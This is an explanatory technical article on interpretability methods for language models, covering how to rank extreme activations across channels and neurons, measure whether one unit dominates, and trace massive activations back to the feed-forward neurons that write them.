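# Extreme activations that come from a single unit: how to find them, read their contexts and test a label

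## Units, activations and the practice of reading top examples

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their simplest and most common methods is to run a large collection of texts or images through the network, find the inputs that produce the highest values of one number, and look for what those inputs share. If the twenty passages with the highest values are all about chess, the researcher labels that number "chess" and goes on to the next number.

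A *unit* is a part of the network that gives one number per input, and that number is its *activation*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any scalar function of the input as a unit, so both a single neuron and a weighted mixture of neurons qualify. The few words used to describe a unit are its *label*, or explanation. Sometimes nearly all the extreme activations come from one unit. Whether that unit deserves a label depends on what sort of unit it is and how its large values arise. Judging this takes some knowledge of what happens inside a layer.

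### One token in one layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the list has 2,048 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes a list of the same length and adds it on:

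$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{norm}(x))$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size before the block reads it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a term much later work has adopted. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out that because blocks can only add to the stream, a large value from one layer stays there until a later layer adds its opposite. Researchers therefore often notice an extreme value at a later layer than the one that produced it.

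One fixed position in the list, say the 300th of the 2,048, is a *channel*. (In image networks, a channel is a feature map, the grid of values that one detector produces across the picture.) In principle, single channels in a transformer should be of no interest. Every block reads the stream through one full matrix of weights and writes to it through another, so one could rotate the coordinate system and all the matrices to match, and have the same model with entirely different channels.

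In practice, a few channels take values far outside the range of the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these exceeded their outlier threshold at some point. They trained a copy with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers' own computation. The copy performed as well as the original, but its extreme values disappeared from the stream and remained only in the coordinates in which the layers computed. Other experiments ruled out normalization and made rounding error unlikely. That left Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting weights in training, as the most likely cause, because it scales its steps for each weight separately. The researchers consider this conclusion tentative. If it is right, an extreme value can be confined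 to one channel because of how training adjusts weights, and this is not evidence that the channel represents a single thing.

The *neurons* sit inside the feed-forward block. Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 of them per layer, four times as many as it has channels, and that ratio is typical. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the block, leaving out constant terms, as

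$$y = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ holds its output weights, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. The neuron's activation is $f(x \cdot k_i)$, which is large when the token's vector lines up with $k_i$. Current models mostly use a gated version with two sets of input weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

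SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so anyone ranking such neurons has to state which sign counts.

In either version, the neuron then multiplies its output weights by its activation and adds the result to the stream. For example, a hypothetical neuron with an activation of 40 and output weights of 3 into one channel and 0.01 into another adds 120 to the first channel and 0.4 to the second. The output weights of the whole block form a matrix with one column per neuron and one row per channel. The block's contribution to a channel is the sum, along that channel's row, of each weight times its neuron's activation, which has 8,192 terms in Llama-3.2-1B. Attention and all the earlier layers also add to the channel. Nothing in the design makes a channel's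 value come from a single source, so any such source has to be found empirically.

### From preferred stimuli to top contexts

Describing a unit by what excites it most is a practice older than the networks discussed here. In the 1950s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex. Neuroscientists call the pictures that make such a cell fire its preferred stimuli, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019).

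By 2013 the equivalent for image networks was familiar enough to attract criticism. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described it as choosing, from images the network has not trained on, those that maximize $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's list of activations and $e_i$ picks out unit $i$. They then replaced $e_i$ with a random direction, which mixes all the units in arbitrary proportions. On both handwritten digits and photographs, the top images for a random direction shared themes about as visibly as those for a single unit. They judged this by eye from a few rows of pictures, which is weak evidence for their conclusion that single units have no special standing. The comparison does show that a coherent-looking list of top images is easy to get, even from a random direction.

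In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) made reading top examples more systematic. They ran 200,000 images through two networks, one trained to recognize objects and the other to recognize scenes, and kept the top images for each unit. To find which part of an image mattered, they covered an 11-by-11-pixel patch at about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the activation changed. They then showed crowd workers the top 60 images for a unit, cut down to the relevant region. The workers wrote down the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the worker's description.

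Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) brought the method to language in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. They named their version "top K contexts" after the top K images of Zhou and colleagues. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and updates a hidden vector at each step. Theirs had two pathways, one trained to predict features of the picture that a caption describes and the other to predict the caption's next word. They ran every sentence of a caption corpus through the network and stored the activations in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each token. Then they sorted each row and read the short word sequences that ended at the highest values. For one unit in the picture pathway, the top 20 contexts were all about home electronics ("and a laptop", "cables on it"). A unit in the next-word pathway tended to activate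 most strongly on a vehicle followed by a verb of travel, as in "other cars driving".

Researchers still follow the same basic procedure, though on a different type of network. They record a unit's activation on every token of a corpus, sort the tokens by activation, and read the passages at the top. Kádár and colleagues explicitly assumed that high activation indicates importance, but sorting doesn't test that assumption. A unit can have a large activation that later layers barely use, while a modest activation elsewhere may decide the output.

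Geva and colleagues applied the procedure to transformer neurons. They randomly selected ten neurons from each of their model's 16 layers, or 160 of 65,536 in total. They computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

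### Why one neuron can respond to several things

A neuron's patterns can be related, so an average of 3.6 patterns does not mean 3.6 separate meanings. For example, one neuron in the sample responded to text that ended in "base" or "bases" and also to military subjects. But many neurons respond to things with no evident connection, a property called *polysemanticity*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

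A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and so cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colors and two neurons. Red gets the pair of activations (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three point in evenly spaced directions. When one color appears alone, the pair identifies it, but the first neuron alone cannot distinguish green from blue because its value is −1/2 for both. A researcher who ranked inputs by this neuron's highest values would call it a red detector, while one who ranked them by its lowest values would find a mixture of green and blue. The scheme also fails when colors appear together, since green and blue sum to (−1, 0), the opposite of red. Superposition therefore suits features rare enough that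 they seldom occur together.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can coexist in the same layer, and suggests that the network may dedicate neurons to its most frequent or important features. A researcher who finds a neuron with one meaning therefore cannot assume that other neurons in the layer also have only one.

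The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get units with one meaning each. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. In the notation of *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with $x$ for a vector of activations,

$$h = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

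The list $h$ is much longer than $x$, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that often just sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$. The first term keeps $\hat{x}$ close to the original vector, and the second pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. The result describes each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each entry of $h$ is a *feature*. Like any other unit, it has an activation on every token, and one can sort those activations and read the top examples. Unlike a channel or a neuron, a feature is part of an approximation to the model, not of the model itself.

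Features are generally easier to interpret than neurons, but *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that some remain hard to interpret as part of a text's meaning. A language model now usually writes each feature's label from the text around its activations. A typical label, for a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B, is "references to specific tech products and their features".

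### A dominant unit and a single source

Two similar results are easy to confuse in a report. In one, a researcher ranks the activations of many units together and finds that a single unit supplies most of the extremes. In the other, a researcher starts from one channel, looks for what produced its extreme values, and finds that nearly all of them came from a single neuron.

One channel can dominate a ranking of top activations. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) ran a prompt about cellular respiration through Gemma-2-2b-it, averaged each channel over all layers and listed the top ten tokens for three channels. Channel 334 reached 2,048 on the marker that opens the input, while channels 1068 and 2106 peaked at 65 and 43.8. Even the tenth value for channel 334 was 130, so that channel would fill the whole top ten if the three lists were merged. The degree of dominance varies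 a good deal between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion rather than word by word from left to right, one channel is up to five times as large as the next at every position in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five largest channels are of similar size, and which one is largest changes from layer to layer.

Identifying what wrote the values requires examining the output weights, because none of these figures shows it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3.2-1B in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. The model has massive activations, which are values thousands of times the typical one in a few fixed channels. They first appear after the feed-forward block of the second layer. The paper traces them to one neuron out of 8,192, number 1417, whose output weights alone very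 nearly reproduce the pattern of large and small channels in the block's output. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a similar neuron, number 7890 in its layer, whose output weights are close to zero except for those into a few channels, such as 2533.

Either result can hold without the other. A channel can rank first because hundreds of neurons each push it slightly in the same direction, or because attention does. And a neuron with large output weights into four channels will raise all four at once. A ranking of channels would then show those four sharing the top, with no dominant unit, even though one neuron caused all the activations in it. Sun and colleagues observe that channels with massive activations do rise together, in almost fixed proportions.

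When one neuron writes a channel's extreme values, the channel's top passages are nearly the same as that neuron's, so a label based on them describes the neuron. The label may have nothing to do with the channel's ordinary values, which come from all the other blocks and neurons that write to the channel.

### What people do with a label

Wrong labels matter because people act on them. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, list manipulating networks and adapting them to new subject areas among the uses of neuron analysis. Roh and colleagues steered a model by changing only its highest-ranked channels, which gave better accuracy than changing all channels in 34 of 57 exam subjects. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses SAE features to detect machine-written text so that a person can check the result, but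 that check depends on how accurately the features are described.

Suppose an operator wants an alarm whenever a model processes text about weapons, and sets it on a unit labeled "weapons". If the unit is also active on recipes, recipes set off the alarm. The label then has low recall, because it fits too few of the inputs that activate the unit. If the unit is active only on firearms, the alarm misses a passage about explosives. The label then has low precision, because the unit is active on too few of the inputs that fit the label. In both cases, the twenty passages that activate the unit most may be about firearms.

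Switching off a unit to edit a model also removes anything the unit contributes that its label leaves out. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* reports that, on a small set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B lost a little accuracy when its largest channel was removed, while LLaDA-8B stopped working altogether when its own largest channel was removed.

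## Ranking extreme activations and measuring whether one unit dominates

Kádár and colleagues sorted each unit's activations separately, so every unit had its own list of top contexts. To find out whether one unit dominates, a researcher needs a single list in which all the units compete for places. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a layer, a point within it and a set of units, for example all 2,048 channels of the residual stream after the second layer.
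2. Run the corpus through the model in batches.
3. Compare each activation with the smallest value on a list of fixed length $k$. If the new value is larger, add it and drop the smallest.
4. Next to each value on the list, store its unit, token, position and document.
5. Count each unit's entries on the finished list and divide by $k$.

The last step gives the fraction of the top $k$ activations that belong to a unit. This fraction has no established name, and *tail share* is a convenient one:

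$$s_u = \frac{n_u}{k}$$

where $n_u$ is the number of entries from unit $u$. If all $N$ units behaved alike, each would have an expected share of $1/N$. For 2,048 channels and a list of 1,000, that is about 0.05%, or half an entry. Chance alone produces some inequality. Among 2,048 identical and independent channels, the luckiest would usually get four or five entries, which is eight to ten times its equal share. A unit with ten times its equal share may therefore be nothing special, while one with a thousand times its equal share certainly is.

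The list has a fixed length because the full set of activations is too large to keep. A million tokens and 2,048 channels make two billion numbers, or about eight gigabytes per layer at four bytes each. If the researcher also wants each unit's mean and standard deviation, a running update is enough. *Welford's method* needs only the previous mean $m_{n-1}$ and a running sum $S_{n-1}$ when value $x_n$ arrives:

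$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - m_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + (x_n - m_{n-1})(x_n - m_n)$$

The variance is $S_n/n$. Computing it instead by subtracting the squared mean from the mean of the squares can lose most of the accuracy when those two numbers are large and close together. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of neurons in a model that reads both images and text, uses Welford's method with 64-bit numbers and checks the results against exact calculations on 24 stored samples. Medians can't be updated exactly in this way, so they require a second pass or an estimate.

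Large values persist in the residual stream from layer to layer, so a researcher who pools 14 layers in one list may count the same event 14 times. A list of 1,000 activations could then cover only about 71 documents. Making a separate list for each layer avoids this.

### Positive and negative extremes

Step 3 needs to specify whether to rank activations by signed value or by absolute value, because −400 comes last by signed value but ahead of 300 by absolute value.

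The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of a neuron's output weights and its ungated input weights ($u_i$ in the earlier formula) flips the sign of its activation on every token but doesn't change what the neuron adds to the stream. Which extremes are positive is therefore an accident of training, and a list of only the highest values would arbitrarily leave out the neuron's strong negative responses.

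Ranking by absolute value includes the large negative activations that a signed ranking misses, but it mixes two sets of contexts. The neuron adds its output weights to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts them when it is negative, so the two sets of passages may have little in common. A sensible compromise is to measure dominance by absolute value, keep the sign of each entry, and read the positive and negative passages separately. Most SAE features are never negative, so the two rankings agree for them.

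### An invented example

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a researcher ranks 2,048 channels with $k = 1{,}000$. Every channel takes random values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that channel A takes the value 400 on the first token of every document.

Channel A has 1,000 such values, and they fill the whole list. Its tail share is 100%, or 2,048 times its equal share. The researcher then reruns the ranking without the first token of each document. The values in the new list run from a little above 6 down to about 4.9 and are spread over hundreds of channels. Channel A's expected count is now about 0.5 entries, the same as any other channel's. Both results are correct, because channel A produces all the extremes in the corpus but has ordinary values on 99.9% of tokens.

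A channel's tail share also depends on the length of the list, $k$. Channel A has only 1,000 extreme values, one per document, so its share falls to 10% at $k = 10{,}000$ and to about 1% at $k = 100{,}000$. A tail share therefore can't be interpreted without its $k$, and shares at several cut-offs are more useful than one.

### Raw values, standard scores and medians

Real channels differ in their ordinary range, and a researcher may want to know which values are extreme for their own channel. The usual tool is the *standard score*, which subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, channel A's mean over all tokens is 0.4 and its variance is

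$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 400^2 - 0.4^2 \approx 160.8$$

so its standard deviation is about 12.7. The value 400 then has a standard score of only about 31.5, although it is 400 times the channel's ordinary spread.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality control, explain that this happens because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to compute its own score. In a sample of $n$ values, no standard score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. For ten values the ceiling is 2.85, so the common rule of flagging scores above 3 never flags anything. Similarly, when a fraction $p$ of a channel's tokens share the same large value, their score cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 31.6 when $p$ is one in a thousand. If channel A took the value 4,000 instead of 400, its score would rise only from 31.5 to 31.6. For very large values, the standard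 score depends much more on how rare they are than on their size.

The handbook recommends replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

$$M = \frac{0.6745\,(x - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes $M$ agree with the standard score on normally distributed data. A thousand outlying values in a million barely move either median, so channel A's value of 400 gets a score of about 400. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show the same effect on ten numbers: eight between 2.1 and 2.6, plus 8.2 and 8.3. The two outliers have standard scores of 1.87 and 1.91 but median-based scores of 25.9 and 26.3.

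Iglewicz and Hoaglin's suggested cut-off of 3.5 does not work for language models. They chose it using simulated samples of 10 to 40 values, and in the invented corpus it would flag about 950,000 ordinary activations. They warn that what counts as surprising depends on sample size. A single draw from a standard normal distribution has a 0.135% chance of reaching 3, but the largest of 40 draws has a 5.3% chance.

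Median-based scaling also fails on any unit that is zero on more than half of all tokens, as nearly all SAE features are, because the MAD is then zero. It can also rank a unit higher merely because its activations are usually small.

Raw activations of different neurons are not comparable, because their scale is arbitrary. If you multiply a gated neuron's ungated input weights by ten and divide its output weights by ten, its activations become ten times as large, but the model computes exactly the same thing. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output weight vector makes the values comparable, since the product is the size of what the neuron adds to the stream. Mao and colleagues include this length when they compare neurons within a block.

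### How the choices pick the winner

Two more channels make the invented example harder. Channel B takes the value 60 on 600 scattered tokens and otherwise behaves normally. Channel C usually varies very little, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but takes the value 3 on 1,000 scattered tokens. Neither channel takes its large values on first tokens.

| Ranking | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | All others |
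|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values, top 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw values, top 10,000 | 10% | 6% | 0% | 84% |
| Raw values, top 1,000, without first tokens | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Standard scores, top 1,000 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Median-based scores, top 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Channel B has the highest standard score, 33.7, because its large values are rarer than those of the other two channels, which both score about 31.5. Channel C has the highest median-based score, 600 compared with 400 for channel A, though a raw value of 3 is unremarkable in any other channel.

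Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. Raw values show which channel has the largest numbers in the residual stream, which matters, for instance, because those numbers dominate the normalization step. Median-based scores show which channel departs furthest from its own typical values. Standard scores are hard to defend for either purpose when the large values are this extreme.

Choosing which tokens to exclude needs as much care. Early tokens often have huge activations because later tokens use them as attention sinks, but the tokens with huge activations are not always the first ones. In LLaMA2-70B, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found massive activations on numerals such as "0" and "2". In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) define the sink in each model as the position with the largest activations, because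 it is not always the first position. Excluding tokens by position would not help with LLaDA-8B, where the same channel has the largest activation at every position.

Excluding a position from the ranking is also different from removing the marker that many models expect at the start of the input, because removing the marker may only move the extreme values to the first word. When Mao and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B random tokens with no start marker, the first token still developed massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) plots the top magnitudes of 18 models on a short input with and without the marker. Reporting both versions is good practice for exclusions in general, and it matches the handbook's advice to run an analysis with and without the suspected outliers.

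### Measuring concentration without a ranking

Tail share depends on a cut-off. Several other measures use all the values, and the most common is *kurtosis*:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean. The fourth power gives far more weight to distant values than the square does, so a few outliers can greatly raise kurtosis. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that the only unambiguous interpretation of kurtosis concerns the extremes, although many people learned that it measures how pointed a distribution's peak is.

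Over all tokens, channel A has a kurtosis of about 986. Kurtosis has the same defect as the standard score, since it would rise only to 998 if the channel's value on first tokens were 4,000 instead of 400.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) instead computes kurtosis across the channels of a single token, at each layer and position. In the invented example with only channel A added, this kurtosis is about 1,995 on every first token and about 3 on every other token. A reported kurtosis of 1,000 could therefore mean either that a channel has rare extremes over a corpus or that a token has a few extreme channels, and the two cases need different follow-up.

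Mao and colleagues use a measure based on entropy. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries, they divide each squared entry by the total and define the *concentration degree* as

$$R(v) = \log d + \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{v_i^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

It is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and $\log d$ when only one entry is nonzero. With natural logarithms, the maximum for 2,048 channels is 7.62. In the example, a first token reaches about 7.47 and an ordinary token about 0.73. The ordinary token's value is above 0 because normally distributed entries vary in magnitude.

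The difference between $R$ and its maximum, $\log d$, equals the entropy of the shares. Entropy is an average of $-\log p_i$, so it cannot be smaller than $-\log p_{\max}$. The largest share is therefore at least $e^{-(\log d - R)}$. For the first token, this lower bound is 86%, and the actual share of channel A is 98.7%.

Mao and colleagues applied the measure to the 8,192 neurons in the block where Llama-3.2-1B's massive activations first appear. For each input channel, they calculated how much every neuron would contribute to the block's output if that channel became very large. For one channel, $R$ was 9.009 out of a possible 9.011, and neuron 1417 accounted for 0.9998 of the squared total. The mean $R$ over all channels was 2.908, which corresponds to an even split among about 450 neurons.

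Kurtosis across channels and $R$ don't depend on which channel is large. If the value 400 appeared in a different channel on each first token, each of those tokens would still have an $R$ of 7.47, but no channel would have an unusual tail share. To show that the same unit dominates throughout, a researcher has to count how often each unit appears among the extreme activations.

*FearCaut-Qwen* records the proportion of samples on which a neuron is among the top 1% of its layer. This measure ignores how large a value is once it is in the top 1%, so if each token counts as a sample, channel A scores 1.1%, against 1% for an ordinary channel. The measure is almost useless for finding a unit that has enormous activations on only a few samples, though it is good at finding units that are often fairly high.

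*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tests common sparsity measures for six desirable properties. Only the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, has all six, though the Hoyer measure does too when the number of values is fixed. One could apply the Gini index to the units' counts on a top list, but the result needs a chance baseline because random counts can also be uneven. If 1,000 entries fall at random on 2,048 equally likely channels, most channels get none and the index is about 0.68 out of 1.

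McClendon and colleagues use two simpler measures for language models in training. The first is the share of the sink token's sum of squared activations held by its three largest channels. In Pythia-410m, this share rose from 55% at training step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. The second is *isolation*, the largest ratio between neighboring channels when a token's channels are sorted by magnitude. A value near 1 means that the top channel is the end of a continuous range, while a high value means that a few channels stand apart. In Pythia-410m, isolation rose from near 1 to about 17.

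They also warn that a rise in the popular ratio of the maximum to the median doesn't prove that the extreme value is growing. In one layer of a small model they trained, the ratio kept rising to about 400 while the largest activation was already shrinking, because the median shrank faster.

### How large the extremes are in current models

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the largest absolute activation in 27 models from eight families. They did this because systems that store activations in a few bits have to choose a numerical range, and one huge value can make that range so wide that ordinary values lose detail.

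They ran the same 5,000 texts through every model. The texts contain about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, reference works and writing in several languages. In each layer, they recorded the residual stream, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks and, in models with gates, the values that enter the gates. They also recorded the embeddings at the start and the normalized output at the end.

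The maxima range from about 120 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Within a family, larger models usually have larger maxima, but the differences between families are much greater. Two models with sparse routing, which use only some of their feed-forward weights on each token, had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size from the same families. Chen and colleagues do not claim that routing is the cause, because they have only two such pairs. In one series of four checkpoints, the maximum rose from 7,648 to 10,240 as training went from 5 to 20 trillion tokens.

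In 22 of the 24 models in the main analysis, the largest value was in the residual stream, so that is the place to start looking for extreme channels. In the other two models, the largest value was in a feed-forward output (GPT-OSS-20B) and in the final normalized output (Qwen3.5-0.8B).

One unusual document can set the maximum, so Chen and colleagues tested how much it varies between samples. They drew five subsamples of 1,000 texts and five of 2,000 from the corpus, and repeated the measurement on four models. The standard deviation of the maximum was at most 10.1% of its mean with 1,000 texts and at most 8.2% with 2,000, which suggests that the order of magnitude is stable. But all the subsamples came from the same 5,000 texts, and two samples of 2,000 share about 800 texts on average, so new corpora could differ more. The test also measured only the size of the maximum, so a different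 channel could have produced it each time.

Fixed thresholds transfer poorly between models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and also over 1,000 times the median magnitude on its token. Twenty of the 24 models in the survey have at least one. Qwen2.5-1.5B has none, despite a maximum of 7,968, because the median on that token is 13.9 and the ratio is only about 573.

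An experiment with eight-bit storage gives indirect evidence of concentration. Chen and colleagues took the layer with the largest values in each of eight models and clipped all values above the 99.9th percentile. For most of the models with medium or high maxima, the signal-to-error ratio fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels. At that level, the total squared error is more than 90% of the sum of the squared original values, so the top 0.1% of values must have held nearly all of that sum. The survey doesn't identify channels, so those values could belong to one channel or many, and readers can't calculate a tail share from it.

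### Plateaus and steep falls

The shape of a top list is a clue to what produced it. Chen and colleagues publish the leading values for each of the 24 models, and four of them show the range:

| Model | Largest | 5th | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 13,248 | 13,184 | 12,224 |
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 696,320 | 696,320 | 667,648 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1,656 | 1,040 | 808 | 294 |
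| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 114 | 22.5 | 3.23 |

These columns come from one location in each model, which may not contain the model's overall maximum. For Qwen2.5-32B, the top published value is 22,144, but activations reach 30,848 at another location. For Qwen3.5-27B, the top published value is 167, but the comparison with its sparse counterpart implies a maximum of about 1,850.

The same list also gives a median and values for the top 1% and top 10%, which should not be combined with the rest. The median covers only the channels of the single token with the peak. The paper does not specify the population behind the percentages, but it must be a different one, because for Qwen2.5-1.5B the top 1% value (3.72) is below the median (13.9), which is impossible within one set of numbers.

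A high plateau, as in Qwen2.5-7B, suggests that the same event happened repeatedly. The clearest case is a start marker. If every document begins with the same marker, a model that reads from left to right gives it the same vector every time, because no tokens come before it. Five thousand documents then contribute 5,000 copies of one value, so a researcher who reads them all sees only one distinct example.

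A steep fall, as in Gemma2-9B, suggests that a few passages produced the top values. These passages may be the most informative contexts in the corpus, or they may come from one corrupted document.

The numbers alone are not enough to support either inference. Exact ties can result from rounding. bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can exactly represent every top-five value in the published list. Near 696,320 it can only represent multiples of 4,096, so activations that differ by thousands can round to the same value. A gentle slope can also occur without any repeated event. In the invented example without first tokens, the 100th value is about 86% of the largest because the corpus contains two billion draws from the same distribution. Qwen2.5-7B differs from that example because its plateau is thousands of times higher than the median of 5 on the peak token.

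The details stored in step 4 can settle most of these cases. If one channel produces 1,000 entries, all at position 0 and each in a different document, the list records a repeated event at the start of the text. If the entries come from one channel but only three documents, the researcher should look for duplicated or damaged text. A channel is a much better candidate for a label if its entries come from hundreds of documents, at varied positions and on varied tokens.

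## Tracing a channel's extreme values to the neuron that writes them

A ranking can show that one channel supplies most of the extremes, but it doesn't show where the values came from. Finding out takes little more than addition, because every block adds its output to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues write the stream after $n$ blocks as the embedding (the vector that first replaced the token) plus everything the blocks have added since. For channel $c$ on token $t$, that is

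$$x_c(t) = e_c(t) + \sum_{b=1}^{n} \Delta^{(b)}_c(t)$$

where $\Delta^{(b)}_c(t)$ is the amount that block $b$ added. A feed-forward block's amount splits further, into one term per neuron:

$$\Delta_c(t) = \sum_j a_j(t)\, w_{cj}$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{cj}$ is its output weight into channel $c$. An attention block's contribution is the sum of the contributions from its heads (parallel sub-units), and each head's contribution can be split further by source token. The decomposition is exact apart from rounding. For Llama-3.2-1B it has one embedding term, 16 attention terms and 131,072 neuron terms.

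Some models, including Google's Gemma 2, normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream. The decomposition still works for them if you multiply each neuron's term by the factor the normalization applied to that channel on that token.

### A neuron's share of an extreme value

The natural measure is the neuron's term divided by the channel's value:

$$r_j(t) = \frac{a_j(t)\, w_{cj}}{x_c(t)}$$

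The shares of all the terms add up to 1, but a single share can be negative or greater than 1. For example, if a channel's value of 400 is the sum of 0.2 from the embedding, −3 from attention, 410 from neuron A and −7.2 from all other neurons together, neuron A's share is 410/400 = 1.025.

The share should come from a layer where the channel is at its extreme. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, one or two early blocks write the extreme values, and one or a few late blocks write nearly equal values of the opposite sign. If a late block adds −397 in the example, the channel drops to 3 and neuron A's share rises to about 137, which is meaningless.

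To measure the share over a corpus, a researcher needs to trace only the tokens on the top list. For a list of 1,000, this takes about 131 million multiplications, far fewer than running the model on the corpus took. The average share doesn't distinguish a neuron with a share of 1 on 700 entries and 0 on the other 300 from a neuron with a share of 0.7 on every entry. Reporting how many entries have the same neuron as their largest contributor separates these cases.

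A large share also doesn't prove that the neuron makes the value unusual. A neuron that adds 90 to the channel on every token has a share of 0.9 in a value of 100, but it does nothing to distinguish that token from the rest. Subtracting averages corrects for this:

$$r'_j(t) = \frac{a_j(t)\, w_{cj} - \overline{a_j w_{cj}}}{x_c(t) - \overline{x_c}}$$

The bars denote averages over the corpus. Even a neuron with a corrected share near 1 is only the last step in producing the extreme value, because its activation depends on what earlier blocks put into its input.

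### Massive activations

Massive activations are the clearest case of extreme values that can be traced to their source. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* introduced the term and the two thresholds given earlier. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the four largest of about 40,000 activations were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

Within a given model, massive activations appear in the same channels and on nearly the same tokens each time. LLaMA2-7B has them in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them in channels 2100 and 4743, on the first token only. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on words with little content, such as "and" and "of". These channels differ from the ones that are often large on many tokens. The same study found 10 channels of that second kind in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B,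 and none of them has massive activations.

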